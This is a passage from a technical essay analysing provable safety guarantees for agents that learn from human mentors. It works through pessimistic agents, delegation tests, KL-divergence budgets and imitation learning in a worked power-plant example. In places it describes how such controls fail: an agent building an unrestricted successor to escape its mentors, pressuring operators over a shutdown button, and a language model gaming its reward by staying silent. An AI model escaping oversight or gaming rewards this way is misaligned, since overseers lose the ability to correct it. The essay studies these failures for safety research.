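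Cohen and Hutter's proof relies on just one such copy, that of the true environment, so it has to allow for the chance that the true environment temporarily loses most of its weight. In the newer proof, every hypothesis has copies that end in loss, and each copy fits the evidence as well as its original until the switch. The newer theorem therefore has no failure probability and does not depend on w_μ. Its proof also does not use the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, although the paper does not mention this.

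### Counting occurrences

Corollary 6 of the paper applies the theorem to an event E that may happen repeatedly. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can always decide whether E is happening, and C is a constant that does not depend on E or L. The optimizing policy can cause the n-th occurrence of E only if

n · log²(n+1) > L · 2^(−K(E)−C),

with logarithms to base 2. The count includes every occurrence, no matter who or what caused it.

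Suppose the right side is 100. For n = 9, the left side is 9 × (log 10)², or about 99.3, which is too small. For n = 10, it is about 119.7. So if E is something an action brings about, only the mentors can have caused its first nine occurrences. From the tenth onward, the corollary no longer rules out that the optimizing policy causes E, but it does not imply that the policy will.

| L · 2^(−K(E)−C) | Occurrences that only a mentor can cause |
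|---|---|
| Below 1 | None |
| 1 | The first |
| 10 | The first 2 |
| 100 | The first 9 |
| 1,000 | The first 36 |
| 10,000 | The first 178 |

The left side grows with n because a program that halts at the n-th occurrence has to specify n as well as E. A larger n takes more bits, so the copies that predict disaster at that occurrence get less weight.

For venting, only the first occurrence matters, since it wrecks the plant. The number of occurrences matters for harm that can recur, such as discharging waste into a river. That number also depends on how the event is defined. "Someone opens the discharge valve" happens once per opening. If the event is instead defined as "the valve is open", it happens at every step until somebody closes the valve, so a single mistake could use up all nine protected occurrences in nine hours.

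Cohen and Hutter's Theorem 11 protects only against the first occurrence of E, because once E has happened without the rewards stopping, the agent discards the copy that the proof relies on. One could apply the theorem again by treating "someone opens the valve for the second time" as a separate event, with a higher β if necessary, though Cohen and Hutter do not do this. Ebtekar and Cohen's inequality covers all the occurrences together and shows how the protection runs out.

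### The best mentor for performance, every mentor for safety

As with the pessimistic agent, we can conclude that E will not happen only if we also assume that the mentor does not cause it. With several mentors, this must hold for every one of them, whereas the capability theorem needs only one good mentor.

Suppose the plant has a steady, a mixed and an alarm mentor, each with a weight of one third. The agent must eventually do about as well as the mixed mentor, who earns the most, even though the other two take up two thirds of the random stints. But whenever the alarm shows during one of the alarm mentor's stints, that mentor vents, however careful the other two are.

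The risk also grows with the number of mentors. If each of ten mentors independently has a 1% chance of causing E at some time while in control, the chance that at least one of them does is about 9.6%. Extra mentors also weaken the capability bound, because each one acts less often. Replacing one mentor with ten equally weighted ones multiplies the term in the bound by 100, and the horizon must be a million times as long to compensate.

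A careless mentor with a low weight may still be in control at the most delicate moments, because the weights govern only the random stints and the safety trigger may call on any mentor. The alarm's first appearance is a simple new event, so with a large enough L the agent hands over control at that moment. If the alarm mentor answers, the plant is lost. The designer could always send safety hand-overs to the steady mentor, and the theorems would still hold, since the paper leaves that choice open. The random stints would remain dangerous, because the capability theorem covers only mentors who take part in them.

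The same asymmetry appears in the counterpart of Cohen and Hutter's Corollary 12. With a large enough L, the agent stays within the combined support of all its mentors, and each added mentor can enlarge that support. Adding the slipping mentor to the other three would put venting in the support at every hour, not just when the alarm shows. Ebtekar and Cohen restrict this result to mentors that are short programs, which excludes humans.

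### Unknown constants and an incomputable agent

Nobody can run the agent as defined, because no program can compute expected values under its prior. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it, and Suwandi examines what such an approximation would have to achieve. One precaution is to hand over control somewhat before the estimated value reaches −1. If this margin is at least as large as the estimation error, the approximate agent never skips a hand-over that the ideal one would make.

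The error at a given moment is hard to know because training limits only the average error. Suwandi shows that the limit on the error in a particular history grows in inverse proportion to that history's probability. For example, an average error of 0.001 bits is compatible with an error of a full bit in a history that comes up once in a thousand training runs. The guarantee is weakest in new situations, where the safety trigger matters most.

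L is also hard to choose, because the paper proves that C exists but does not give its value, and no general procedure can compute K(E). A designer could get an upper limit on K(E) by writing a program that detects E, but the approach is meant for catastrophes that nobody knows how to specify. Small mistakes matter because every extra bit in K(E) or C halves the right side of the inequality. If the designer believes the right side is 100 but the true total of K(E) and C is ten bits higher than assumed, the right side is only about 0.1 and even the first occurrence is unprotected. If K(E) and C totaled 100 bits, L would have to be about 10³⁰ to protect against the first occurrence.

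### Harmless novelty and successor agents

The agent cannot tell good new events from bad ones. "Someone boosts" takes about as many bits to describe as "someone vents", so an L that protects against venting restricts boosting about as much. If the right side of the inequality is 100 for boosting, the mentors have to boost nine times before the agent may. With the mixed mentor, that takes 180 mentor actions on average. Ebtekar and Cohen note that an achievement beyond all the mentors may be out of the agent's reach for the same reason. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that these mentors are safe.

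The restriction affects a limited number of moments. The stopping probabilities along any one history add up to less than 1, so fewer than (L+1)/c moments can reach the level at which the theorem guarantees a hand-over. But there may be no practical way to predict when the last of them will come. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to happen for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

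A mentor who takes over after something has gone wrong can do anything up to shutting the agent down. The optimizing policy plans as if these hand-overs will never happen. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this to an older proposal, in which an agent plans as if its shutdown button did nothing and so has no reason to protect the button. Such an agent may still notice that its operators expect the button to work, and may try to persuade them otherwise or gain power over them. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust because the agent's own predictions trigger the hand-over.

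That expectation fails if the agent builds a successor without the restriction. A mentor could then take control of the original agent but be unable to stop the new one. If a short program could recognize the building of a successor, Corollary 6 would prevent the agent from being the first to build one. But a successor might be an ordinary-looking piece of software or a set of instructions to someone else, and a program that recognized all of these could be very long.

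## A mentor who is safe but suboptimal

The steady and mixed mentors never wreck the plant, but they earn only 0.6 and 0.615 an hour, while constant boosting would earn 0.9. This shortfall does not weaken the safety arguments, because none of them depends on what the mentor earns.

How much the agent is sure to earn depends on the benchmark that each reward guarantee uses.

| Agent | Benchmark | Guarantee with the mixed mentor | Guarantee with the steady mentor |
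|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Best possible policy, from the first step | Close to 0.9 | None |
| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor, from the agent's current position | At least 0.615 | At least 0.6 |
| Plaut and colleagues | The mentor, on a separate run from the same start | None, because this mentor chooses at random | Close to 0.6 |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | The best mentor, from the agent's current position | At least 0.615 | At least 0.6 |

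The figures are hourly averages that the agents approach over long runs or long horizons. For the two agents judged from their current position, the figures apply only if the plant is still standing. With the steady mentor, no guarantee rules out losing 0.3 an hour forever, which is 2,628 a year.

### One missing demonstration

Kosoy's agent can reach 0.9 with the mixed mentor because it sees the rewards and makes its own plans. It needs the mentor only to show that boosting is safe. But in every state, the mentor must sometimes take an optimal action. If there is even one state where the mentor never does, the agent can end up worse off than the mentor. The following example is not in Kosoy's paper.

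Suppose the plant has a turbine that is either cold or warm. When it is cold, the operator can hold for a reward of 0.6 an hour or spend an hour warming it up for no reward. When it is warm, the operator can run it for a reward of 0.9 an hour or spend an hour cooling it down for no reward. When the turbine is cold, the mentor holds 95% of the time and warms it up 5% of the time as a test, but always cools it down again. Neither habit loses long-term value, since the operator can always warm the turbine up later.

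The best plan is to warm the turbine up and keep running it. An agent that followed this plan and used Kosoy's delegation test would warm the turbine up, because the mentor sometimes does. Because the mentor never runs the turbine, the agent would then delegate, and the mentor would cool the turbine down. This cycle would repeat forever, and the agent would earn nothing, while the mentor alone would average about 0.54. An agent that planned only with actions the mentor might take would hold and earn 0.6, but that is a different algorithm, which Kosoy's theorem does not cover.

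### An agent that ignores rewards

Plaut and colleagues note that their algorithms do not use rewards, even when the agent could observe them. They say that comparing the agent with the mentor is arguably more general than comparing it with the best policy, since the mentor may be optimal. When the mentor is suboptimal, the comparison with the mentor is also a weaker standard.

In the plant with the pressure gauge, boosting is safe up to a pressure of 0.6. Suppose the pressure each hour is a random number between 0 and 1, regardless of earlier actions, and a timid mentor follows a fixed rule of boosting only up to 0.05. This mentor averages 0.615, while boosting up to 0.6 would average 0.78. The agent learns the mentor's threshold and has no reason to look for a better one.

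The agent also cannot do much better than the mentor by accident. If both face the same random draws over 100 million steps, with the rates given earlier and L = 1, their runs diverge with probability at most about 1%. The agent's average therefore stays within about 0.01 of the mentor's. The paper states only the lower limit, but the same reasoning gives the upper one.

An agent with a safe but unproductive fallback can do better by learning from results. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, abstaining fills the role of a steady mentor, and the agent can earn more by committing to its task policy.

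### The coin-flip mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent outperforms its mentor in one small case. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. For every β, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half with probability 1 (Theorem 15).

By Corollary 6, the agent's discounted future reward must be worth at least about 3/4 at every late enough step. Suppose the agent picks tails at such a step and heads never gets ahead in the count from then on. Earlier rewards weigh more, so the best remaining sequence alternates tails, heads, tails, heads. Its value is

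1/2 + γ/(2(1+γ)),

which is below 3/4 because tails comes first. With γ at 0.9, it is 0.737. Heads must therefore get ahead within some number of steps K. Joining such stretches together gives a long-run share of heads of at least 1/2 + 1/(2K).

The proof's formula for K gives 48 when γ is 0.9 and 734 when γ is 0.99, so the guaranteed share of heads is about 51% and 50.07%, respectively. At 51%, the agent averages 0.755, which closes only about 2% of the gap between the mentor's 0.75 and the optimum of 1. The agent may do far better in practice, since it can see that heads gives more reward, but the proof relies only on Corollary 6, rare queries, and the fact that the environment and the agent's own policy are deterministic.

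A similar calculation, not in the paper, applies to the mixed mentor. Just after a boost, the hours ahead must still be worth at least 0.615, so the agent must boost again soon. With γ at 0.9, it must boost in at least 9% of hours, which raises its guaranteed average from 0.615 to 0.627. With γ at 0.99, the guaranteed average rises only to 0.616.

The effect can be larger with several mentors. Suppose the Golden Handcuffs agent has one mentor who boosts by day and holds by night, and another who does the opposite, each in 12-hour shifts. Each mentor earns 0.75 on average. At almost every step, the agent must match the mentor with the better prospects from that moment. With γ at 0.9, those prospects average about 0.795, so the agent must eventually earn at least that much on average, which is more than either mentor earns. Always copying whichever mentor is boosting would earn 0.9. Ebtekar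 and Cohen do not work out this case, but the lower bound of about 0.795 follows from their theorem.

Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether an extremely pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor, and Theorem 15 shows that it does not. Suppose an observer gives even odds to a fair coin and one slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the bias. With the agent, the observer is certain to become that sure if the bias is small enough.

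Theorem 11 also applies to this event, which a program can easily recognize. With β close enough to 1, the agent probably does not take the action that first makes the observer 99% sure, so the mentor probably does. This conclusion, which Cohen and Hutter do not draw, means that the agent can create a situation in which an ordinary coin flip by the mentor completes an event that the mentor alone would probably never have caused. This is a harmless case of the hand-over problem that Theorem 11 leaves open.

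### Would a pessimistic agent outperform a person?

In more complex environments, Cohen and Hutter have only informal arguments that the agent would beat its mentor. They acknowledge that the one stronger performance result for general environments is asymptotic optimality, which is incompatible with safety. Whether the agent beats its mentor matters because a program that imitated the mentor could also be expected to match the mentor's performance with fewer and fewer queries, so the main advantage of a pessimistic agent would be better performance.

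Their first argument starts from an agent with no pessimism, which trusts its most probable world-model. They consider such an agent close to optimal by definition, whereas people are not, so it should do much better than a person on most tasks. A more pessimistic agent should still do somewhat better than a person, unless performance drops sharply as β rises.

The weakness is that the agent is optimal only relative to its beliefs. When the plant agent cannot tell boosting from venting, trusting a single model gives it an even chance of wrecking the plant. Full Bayesian averaging does not solve this. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that an agent maximizing expected reward may never become optimal if it believes exploring would lose it too much reward.

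In the second argument, Cohen and Hutter hesitantly suggest that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have observed. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to exploit such patterns.

The safety theorem may require a β much higher than 99%, but for patterns that the agent can keep observing, such extreme pessimism requires only a moderate amount of extra data. Suppose each observation doubles the odds that a pattern is real, starting from even odds. The agent is then more than 99% sure after seven observations, and its doubt falls below 10⁻⁷ after 24 and below 10⁻³⁵ after 117.

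The pattern is hard to use because thousands of isolated boosts may show that boosting yields a reward of 0.9, but they cannot rule out a model in which a week of constant boosting ruins the plant. That model fits the evidence until someone boosts for a week. The argument is therefore convincing when the agent can improve by doing familiar things at better times, and much weaker when it would have to do something new. Cohen and Hutter leave the question to experiments, and regard these arguments as motivation for their theorems rather than part of them.

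### Variety and caution

A mentor who tries more things gives the agent more to learn from. The table shows the average time the agents in the two-hypothesis plant examples take to learn that boosting is safe. As before, the pessimistic agent already knows its mentor's policy.

| Mentor's share of boosts | Mentor's average reward | Wait for Kosoy's agent | Wait for the pessimistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
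| 0 | 0.6 | Forever | Forever |
| 1% | 0.603 | 100 hours | About 133,000 hours (15 years) |
| 5% | 0.615 | 20 hours | About 5,300 hours |
| 50% | 0.75 | 2 hours | About 53 hours |

If the mentor boosts ten times as often, the wait for a first boost becomes ten times shorter for Kosoy's agent and a hundred times shorter for the pessimistic agent. The pessimistic agent's wait shrinks more because a mentor who boosts more often also earns more reward, so the agent queries the mentor more often and sees a boost in a larger share of those queries. Each agent loses roughly 0.3 units of reward an hour while waiting for the mixed mentor's first boost, which adds up to about 6 units for Kosoy's agent and about 1,600 for the pessimistic agent.

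But variety also adds actions to the mentor's support, and an action that is safe occasionally may not be safe all the time. Suppose ten boosts in a row would wreck the plant, and an hour of holding resets the count. The mixed mentor, who chooses afresh each hour, has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of boosting ten times in a row in a year. Yet after nine boosts, the mentor still has a 5% chance of choosing a tenth, so that boost is in the support. An agent free to do anything in the mentor's support could wreck the plant in its first ten hours.

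The mixed mentor is also no longer sane in Kosoy's sense, because the first condition must hold even in states that the mentor would almost never reach alone. A guarantee about unprecedented events still helps. "Ten boosts in a row" is easy to describe, so with enough pessimism the agent will not be the first to do it. But five boosts in a row are harmless, and the same level of pessimism may also stop the agent from being the first to do that, since the mixed mentor would do it only about once in 365 years of continuous work.

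A more careful mentor could boost 5% of the time after an hour of holding, and never twice in a row. Ten boosts in a row would then be outside the support. An agent confined to the support could earn 0.75 an hour by alternating between boosting and holding. The best safe plan, nine boosts followed by one hold, earns 0.87 an hour.

Kosoy's theorem would not apply to this mentor either, because after a single boost the optimal action is to boost again, which the mentor never does. A sane mentor would have to boost sometimes after eight boosts in a row but never after nine. To show the agent the best safe plan without permitting a disaster, the mentor must know exactly how many boosts in a row are safe.

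## A mentor who makes random errors

The slipping mentor holds and boosts like the mixed mentor but accidentally vents once in 10,000 choices. None of the papers behind the four agents analyses such a mentor, so the consequences below are inferences from the papers' definitions and algorithms, except where a named source proves them.

Some guarantees still hold when the mentor makes random errors. Cohen and Hutter allow a mentor who chooses at random, as do Ebtekar and Cohen, so their agents still match the mentor's performance in the long run, although the errors lower that performance. Theorem 11 also still holds, because it assumes nothing about how careful the mentor is. Random errors are a problem for guarantees that treat "the mentor might do this" as evidence that an action is safe.

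### When no action is impossible

Corollary 12 concerns actions that the mentor has zero probability of taking. If a human mentor always has some chance, however small, of taking any given action by mistake, there are no such actions, and the corollary guarantees nothing at any β.

Sanity fails just as abruptly, because a positive chance of venting in a single state violates its first condition.

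### How one slip can eliminate the truth

Suppose Kosoy's agent nevertheless assumes that its mentor is sane. Each of its hypotheses then describes an environment and a mentor who is sane in that environment. If the mentor vents during a delegation, the agent assigns zero probability to every hypothesis in which the mentor never vents, including the one that describes the plant correctly.

If the mentor vents once by mistake, the only hypotheses that survive are those that gave the mentor some chance of venting. Each of them assumes a sane mentor, so each also implies that venting, which is actually fatal, preserves long-term value. Venting then passes the delegation test in that state, and the agent may vent without asking.

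If the slip visibly wrecks the plant, those hypotheses are ruled out too, and rescaling the agent's probabilities would require dividing by zero. Kosoy lets the algorithm do anything in this case, such as returning to equal probabilities, because under the paper's assumptions the case can arise only after the agent has discarded the true hypothesis.

A slip that does no visible harm is more dangerous for the agent's learning. Suppose venting gives a reward of 0.9, like boosting, but wrecks the plant one time in ten. The agent has two hypotheses. In the correct one, the mentor sometimes boosts and never vents. The other swaps the effects of boosting and venting, along with the mentor's habits. Now the mentor vents by accident and the plant survives. The agent drops the correct hypothesis because it rules out the mentor venting. The agent then vents every hour and wrecks the plant after about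 ten hours on average.

This does not happen often, because the agent stops delegating once it has seen a boost, and the mentor boosts 500 times as often as it slips. A slip comes first in only about one run in 500. An agent whose hypotheses correctly allow for slips is much less safe than one that falsely believes the mentor never slips. Kosoy's test checks only whether a probability is zero, so it blocks nothing for an agent that allows for slips, which leaves an even chance of venting in the first hour.

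### A wrong answer becomes a precedent

If a mentor gives two different answers to the same input, the distance in Plaut and colleagues' local generalization inequality is zero, so the inequality holds only if both answers are equally safe. In the plant with the pressure gauge, boosting at a pressure of 0.9 has a 15% risk of wrecking the plant, and holding has none. A mentor who usually holds at 0.9 but once boosts there violates the inequality for every L, because 0.15 is greater than L × 0.

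Adding the time to the input would make every input unique but would not solve the problem. If the clock runs from 0 to 1 over 100 million steps, a slip may be only one hundred-millionth away from a correct answer at the same pressure. L would then have to be at least 15 million, and the bound on added risk is proportional to L. The class of possible mentor policies would also have to include every pattern of isolated exceptions, which would make it too rich to learn.

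The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues also cannot retract a bad answer. Whenever the agent asks because an input is unfamiliar, it permanently stores the input with the mentor's answer. Suppose the mentor mistakenly boosts at pressure 0.9 on such a query. The plant will probably survive, and the agent now has a precedent for boosting there. With ε at 0.0001, boosting counts as familiar at every pressure from 0.8999 to 0.9001. If pressures are spread evenly, about 20,000 of the next 100 million steps fall in that range. Later correct answers do not cancel the precedent, because the agent searches only for earlier answers that match the action it is considering.

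The agent will boost there only if its predictor proposes it. If the candidate policies are simple thresholds, the predictor soon learns that the threshold is near 0.6 and stops proposing boosts at 0.9. If the policies can instead switch back and forth many times, a wrong proposal could come much later. That proposal would trigger a query if not for the false precedent, which leads the agent to boost at a risk of 15%. The proof allows a risk of at most Lε, or 0.005% when L is 0.5.

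In this example, the agent stores up to about 10,000 answers, so a mentor who makes an error once in 10,000 answers leaves about one false precedent. Errors on the random training queries create no false precedents, because the algorithm uses those answers only to train the predictor.

### How wrong answers slow the learning

Slips also weaken the bound on the predictor's mistakes. Plaut and colleagues' first reduction multiplies the predictor's regret bound for k answers by T/k to get a bound over T steps. When no candidate policy matches every answer, the usual bound for k answers is of order √k, so the bound over T steps rises to order T/√k. With 100 million steps and a million answers, ignoring constants and logarithms, that bound is 100,000, compared with about 100 when some candidate policy matches every answer.

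This regret is the number of times the agent disagrees with the mentor's actual answers, minus the number for the best candidate. A bound on it also limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor meant to do. If each answer is independently flipped with probability p, every departure adds 1−2p to expected regret. When p is small, expected regret is therefore nearly equal to the number of departures.

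The second reduction gives an added risk of at most L·ε·T/√k and a number of queries of order

k + T/√k + 1/εⁿ,

where n is the dimension of the input. For the risk to tend to zero, ε must shrink faster than √k/T, which makes 1/εⁿ grow faster than (T/√k)ⁿ. When n is 2, this is T²/k. Because k is smaller than T, T²/k is larger than T, so the bound permits a query on every step. Higher dimensions only make the term larger. With two or more dimensions, therefore, these reductions no longer give both a vanishing risk and a vanishing rate of queries.

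In one dimension they still can. If k is T^0.8 and ε is T^(−0.8), the risk is of order T^(−0.2) and the number of queries of order T^0.8. At 100 million steps, this is a risk of 2.5% and 2.5 million queries, compared with 1% and a million queries for a mentor who never makes errors. This result assumes that no false precedents have formed.

The calculation shows that the proof fails, but it does not rule out an algorithm that works. The √k bound allows for any pattern of wrong answers, including one an adversary designed. Independent slips are much easier to learn from. Suppose there are N candidate policies that choose between two actions, and the agent knows the slip rate p, which is below one half. The agent gives the candidates equal initial probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule, and predicts the action chosen by candidates whose probabilities sum to more than one half.

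Whenever this prediction differs from the intended action, the agent has given the intended answer a probability of at most one half, although its true probability is 1−p. The answer is then worth at least ln 2 − H(p) of information on average, where H(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p). The agent can gain at most ln N in total, so on the steps where it sees the answer, its expected number of mistakes is at most

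ln N / (ln 2 − H(p)).

For a million candidates, the limit is about 20 mistakes whether the mentor is perfect or errs once in 10,000 answers. It rises to 38 if the mentor errs once in ten answers, and to 686 if four answers in ten are wrong. For a finite class, the damage to the learning rate can therefore be repaired when errors are independent and the agent knows how common they are, but the false precedents need a separate remedy.

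*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) presents an algorithm that imitates a noisy expert and chooses when to ask for the expert's action. Its regret is at most that of the regression method it uses to predict those actions. The number of queries also depends on the eluder dimension of the model class, which roughly measures how long new inputs can keep surprising a learner. Being able to ask is valuable because learning only from a noisy expert's recorded demonstrations can require a prohibitive number of them. Neither the regret bound nor the query bound limits the probability of irreversible harm.

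Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, study a program that must produce new strings from an unknown language while an opponent reveals correct examples. For a finite class of N languages, their algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 19 for a million languages. It gives zero weight to any language that lacks a revealed string, so one false example would eliminate the true language, much as one mentor error does in Kosoy's algorithm. Their extension to noisy opponents avoids this, with a mistake bound that grows as the opponent's examples get worse. But the program can always continue after a mistake, so this result does not cover irreversible harm either.

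### Doing often what the mentor did once

Under a guarantee based on the mentor's support, an action the mentor took once by accident counts the same as one the mentor takes habitually. An agent that maximizes reward may therefore repeat the accidental action frequently.

Suppose opening a discharge valve skips a cleaning step and adds 0.01 to the plant's reward for that hour. The nearby river can recover from one discharge a year but not from one an hour. The mentor opens the valve by accident once in 10,000 choices, or about once every 14 months of continuous work. An agent that copied the action whenever it increased the reward would open the valve every hour, or 8,760 times a year.

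Theorem 11 can ensure that the pessimistic agent isn't the first to open the valve. Once the mentor has opened it by mistake, the theorem no longer covers single discharges, and the agent has seen that a discharge brings a higher reward and no penalty. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the theorem may still rule out "ten discharges in a day", which nobody has yet caused. The Golden Handcuffs agent can leave more than the first discharge to its mentors, but their slips count towards the total. If the guarantee reserves the first nine discharges for mentors, a mentor with this slip rate uses them up after about 90,000 actions on average.

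A common way to limit frequency is to penalize the agent for departing from the mentor's probabilities. Developers of language models do this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence, on average, the agent's actions would give an observer that the agent was acting rather than the mentor. It is measured here in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If the mentor never takes an action, any policy that might take it has an infinite KL divergence from the mentor, so no finite limit on the divergence allows that policy.

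Because this mentor sometimes vents by mistake, a policy that is certain to vent within some period can have a finite KL divergence from the mentor's policy. The minimum is ln(1/P) nats, where P is the probability that the mentor vents in that period. This gives the following values for the mentor who makes random errors.

| Period | Mentor's chance of venting | Cost of being certain to vent |
|---|---|---|
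| One hour | 0.01% | 9.2 nats |
| One day | 0.24% | 6.0 nats |
| One month | 7% | 2.7 nats |
| One year | 58% | 0.5 nats |

The number of nats needed to vent in a given hour grows slowly as the mentor becomes more careful. If slips were a hundred thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, venting would take 20.7 nats, a little more than twice as many.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues tested a language model that had to stay close to a base model, within a budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation. The base model was an ordinary text predictor. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

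With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, which made the student say nothing too. It used much of its budget in the first few replies. Further silence then used very little, because the base model now gave silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. A budget of 10 nats is enough for behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that fraction of the training conversations had a teacher who kept replying with silence. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases.

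The agent exploited probability that the base model had assigned without good evidence, whereas a mentor's real slip puts probability on the harmful action even in a perfect model of the mentor. A reward maximizer can amplify either. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones when the budget was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend setting a budget for total divergence rather than for divergence per token (a short piece of text the model produces).

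Other measures of distance can be worse. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability. A limit of 5% would let an agent give up to a 5% probability to a harmful plan that its mentor would never follow.

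### Copying the mentor's frequencies

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a more cautious agent, which has no reward to maximize and only tries to act as its demonstrator would. It keeps the most probable models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Where the models disagree, these probabilities sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks the demonstrator for help. The demonstrator may choose actions at random, and the environment never resets.

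A parameter α sets how many models the agent keeps. The agent keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all the models ranked above it. The agent keeps the true model forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior probability. The mentor's slips do not change this bound, because the true model predicts them at the right rate.

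Suppose the true model is in the set and the agent asks with probability q. The agent's own probability of taking an action is at most p, the demonstrator's probability of taking it. The demonstrator can also take it during a query, with probability qp. In total, the action has a probability of at most

(1+q) · p.

For the slipping mentor, the chance of venting is therefore at most 2 in 10,000 each hour, even while the agent knows very little. Over a day it is at most about 0.48%, compared with 0.24% for the mentor alone. If w is 0.1 and α is 0.001, there is also at most a 1% chance that the true model ever drops out. This inequality follows directly from the agent's definition, though the paper does not state it separately.

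The published theorem on unlikely events is broader and much weaker. It covers any event B in the first t steps, including irreversible ones. Let P be the probability of B if the demonstrator always acts, let A be the number of actions, and let S = t²·A·α⁻³·(24/w + 12). The probability that B happens under the imitator, and that the true model stays in the set throughout, is at most

S / [ln(S/(27P)) − 3 ln ln(1 + S^(1/3)/(3P^(1/3)))]³.

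The bound tends to zero as P does, but very slowly. For three actions, the same w and α, and a year of hourly steps, S is about 5.8 × 10¹⁹, and the bound is below 1 only if P is smaller than about 1 in 10^1,680,000. It therefore gives no information about the slipping mentor, or about any realistic human error.

The theorem also assumes that the models include the true demonstrator, and that neither the demonstrator nor the environment reacts differently depending on who chose an action. Queries become rare because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is at most A·α⁻³·(24/w + 12). In the example, however, this bound is about 756 billion.

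Cohen, Hutter and Nanda did much better in a simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client leaves for good after strong evidence that the recommendations no longer follow the preferred mix. An agent limited only to restaurants the demonstrator might recommend could lose such clients by recommending the same one every night. The imitator considered about half a million possible models of the demonstrator. It asked the demonstrator for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

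An imitator does not try to outperform its mentor. To allow some improvement, Cohen and colleagues let a reward maximizer diverge from this cautious imitator within a KL budget. As long as the true model stays in the set, the imitator never assigns an action more probability than the mentor does, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the mentor. An ordinary Bayesian imitator does not guarantee this, because if it assigns a 1% probability to something the mentor never does, even an agent identical to the imitator has infinite KL divergence from the mentor.

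This result covers irreversible harm because it applies to one unbroken lifetime, but Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent will avoid a harmful act only if the demonstrators never attempt it. The figures in the table still apply to a mentor who makes random errors. A budget of 1 nat for a day would allow the agent to raise the chance of venting from 0.24% to about 26%. A budget of 0.01 nats would limit that chance to about 1.2%, but would also leave little room to improve on the mentor. The agent may have to refuse to act and ask for help when no action fits the budget, and nobody yet knows how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently.

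### Thresholds in place of zero

An obvious fix is to replace "the mentor would never do this" with "the mentor would do this less than 1% of the time". For Kosoy's agent, this restores much of the delegation test's value. Suppose that under both hypotheses the mentor slips at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and that the agent takes an action only if the mentor has at least a 1% chance of taking it under every surviving hypothesis. It now delegates until it can tell boosting from venting.

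In the plant where venting causes a wreck one time in ten, each boost multiplies the odds in favour of the correct hypothesis by about 550, and each slip that does no visible harm divides them by the same factor. If the agent discards hypotheses below a probability of 0.001, it needs two more boosts than slips to settle on the correct one. This takes about 40 delegations on average, compared with 20 if one more boost than slips were enough. It also lowers the chance that slips make the agent settle on the wrong hypothesis from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 300,000.

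No published theorem covers this version. Kosoy's proof relies on every permitted action, including the mentor's own, preserving long-term value. A new proof would have to account for the damage from the mentor's errors during delegation and assume a gap between the rate of errors and the rate of useful demonstrations. If a mentor rarely uses an essential emergency procedure, the agent may never get permission to use it alone.

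A threshold is less effective in Corollary 12. It makes the event easier for a program to recognize, because a rough estimate of the mentor's probabilities is enough, but it also lets the mentor cause the event. Once the mentor does anything with a probability below 1%, even pressing the wrong light switch, the event has a precedent and Theorem 11 no longer protects against other actions in the category. One could apply the theorem separately to the second such action, the third and so on. But if counting takes as many bits as in Ebtekar and Cohen's inequality, protection for the first hundred would require 1−β to be about 4,400 times smaller than for the first alone. Even with a threshold, the program would need a detailed model of the mentor, which already makes the required β extreme.

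A threshold also limits amplification without preventing it. If an agent may take only actions to which the mentor gives at least a 1% probability, it can take such an action at most 100 times as often as the mentor would in the same situation, whereas without a threshold there is no limit.

### Asking more than once

Slips are random, so a second answer can expose them. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, the agent could require two matching answers from nearby inputs before it treated an action as familiar. If slips occur independently once in 10,000 answers, two answers are both wrong about once in 100 million times. Over roughly 10,000 small regions, the expected number of false precedents would fall from about 1 to about 0.0001. The agent would need about twice as many queries of this kind, so their number would still grow at the same rate.

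This protects what the agent learns, but not the plant during queries. When any of the four agents asks because it is unsure, the mentor's action takes effect immediately. To catch a slip before it does damage, the mentor would have to name an action and then confirm it. Taking a majority vote of three independent answers would reduce a slip rate of 1 in 10,000 to at most about 1 in 33 million.

The majority vote is in effect a new mentor with a lower but nonzero slip rate. Corollary 12 still guarantees nothing for this mentor, and sanity still fails. The lower rate helps only with guarantees that depend on how often the mentor errs, such as the imitator's limit of (1+q)p. Repetition also doesn't help with the alarm mentor, who would vent all three times.

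## A mentor who occasionally causes a catastrophe

Besides misleading the learner, a mentor who slips while in control can wreck the plant directly. None of the four proofs rules this out, so the risk depends on how often the mentor acts. The papers do not calculate that risk, so the estimates below combine their published rates with the mentor's error rate of 1 in 10,000, ignoring constants and assuming that slips do not change how often the agent asks for help.

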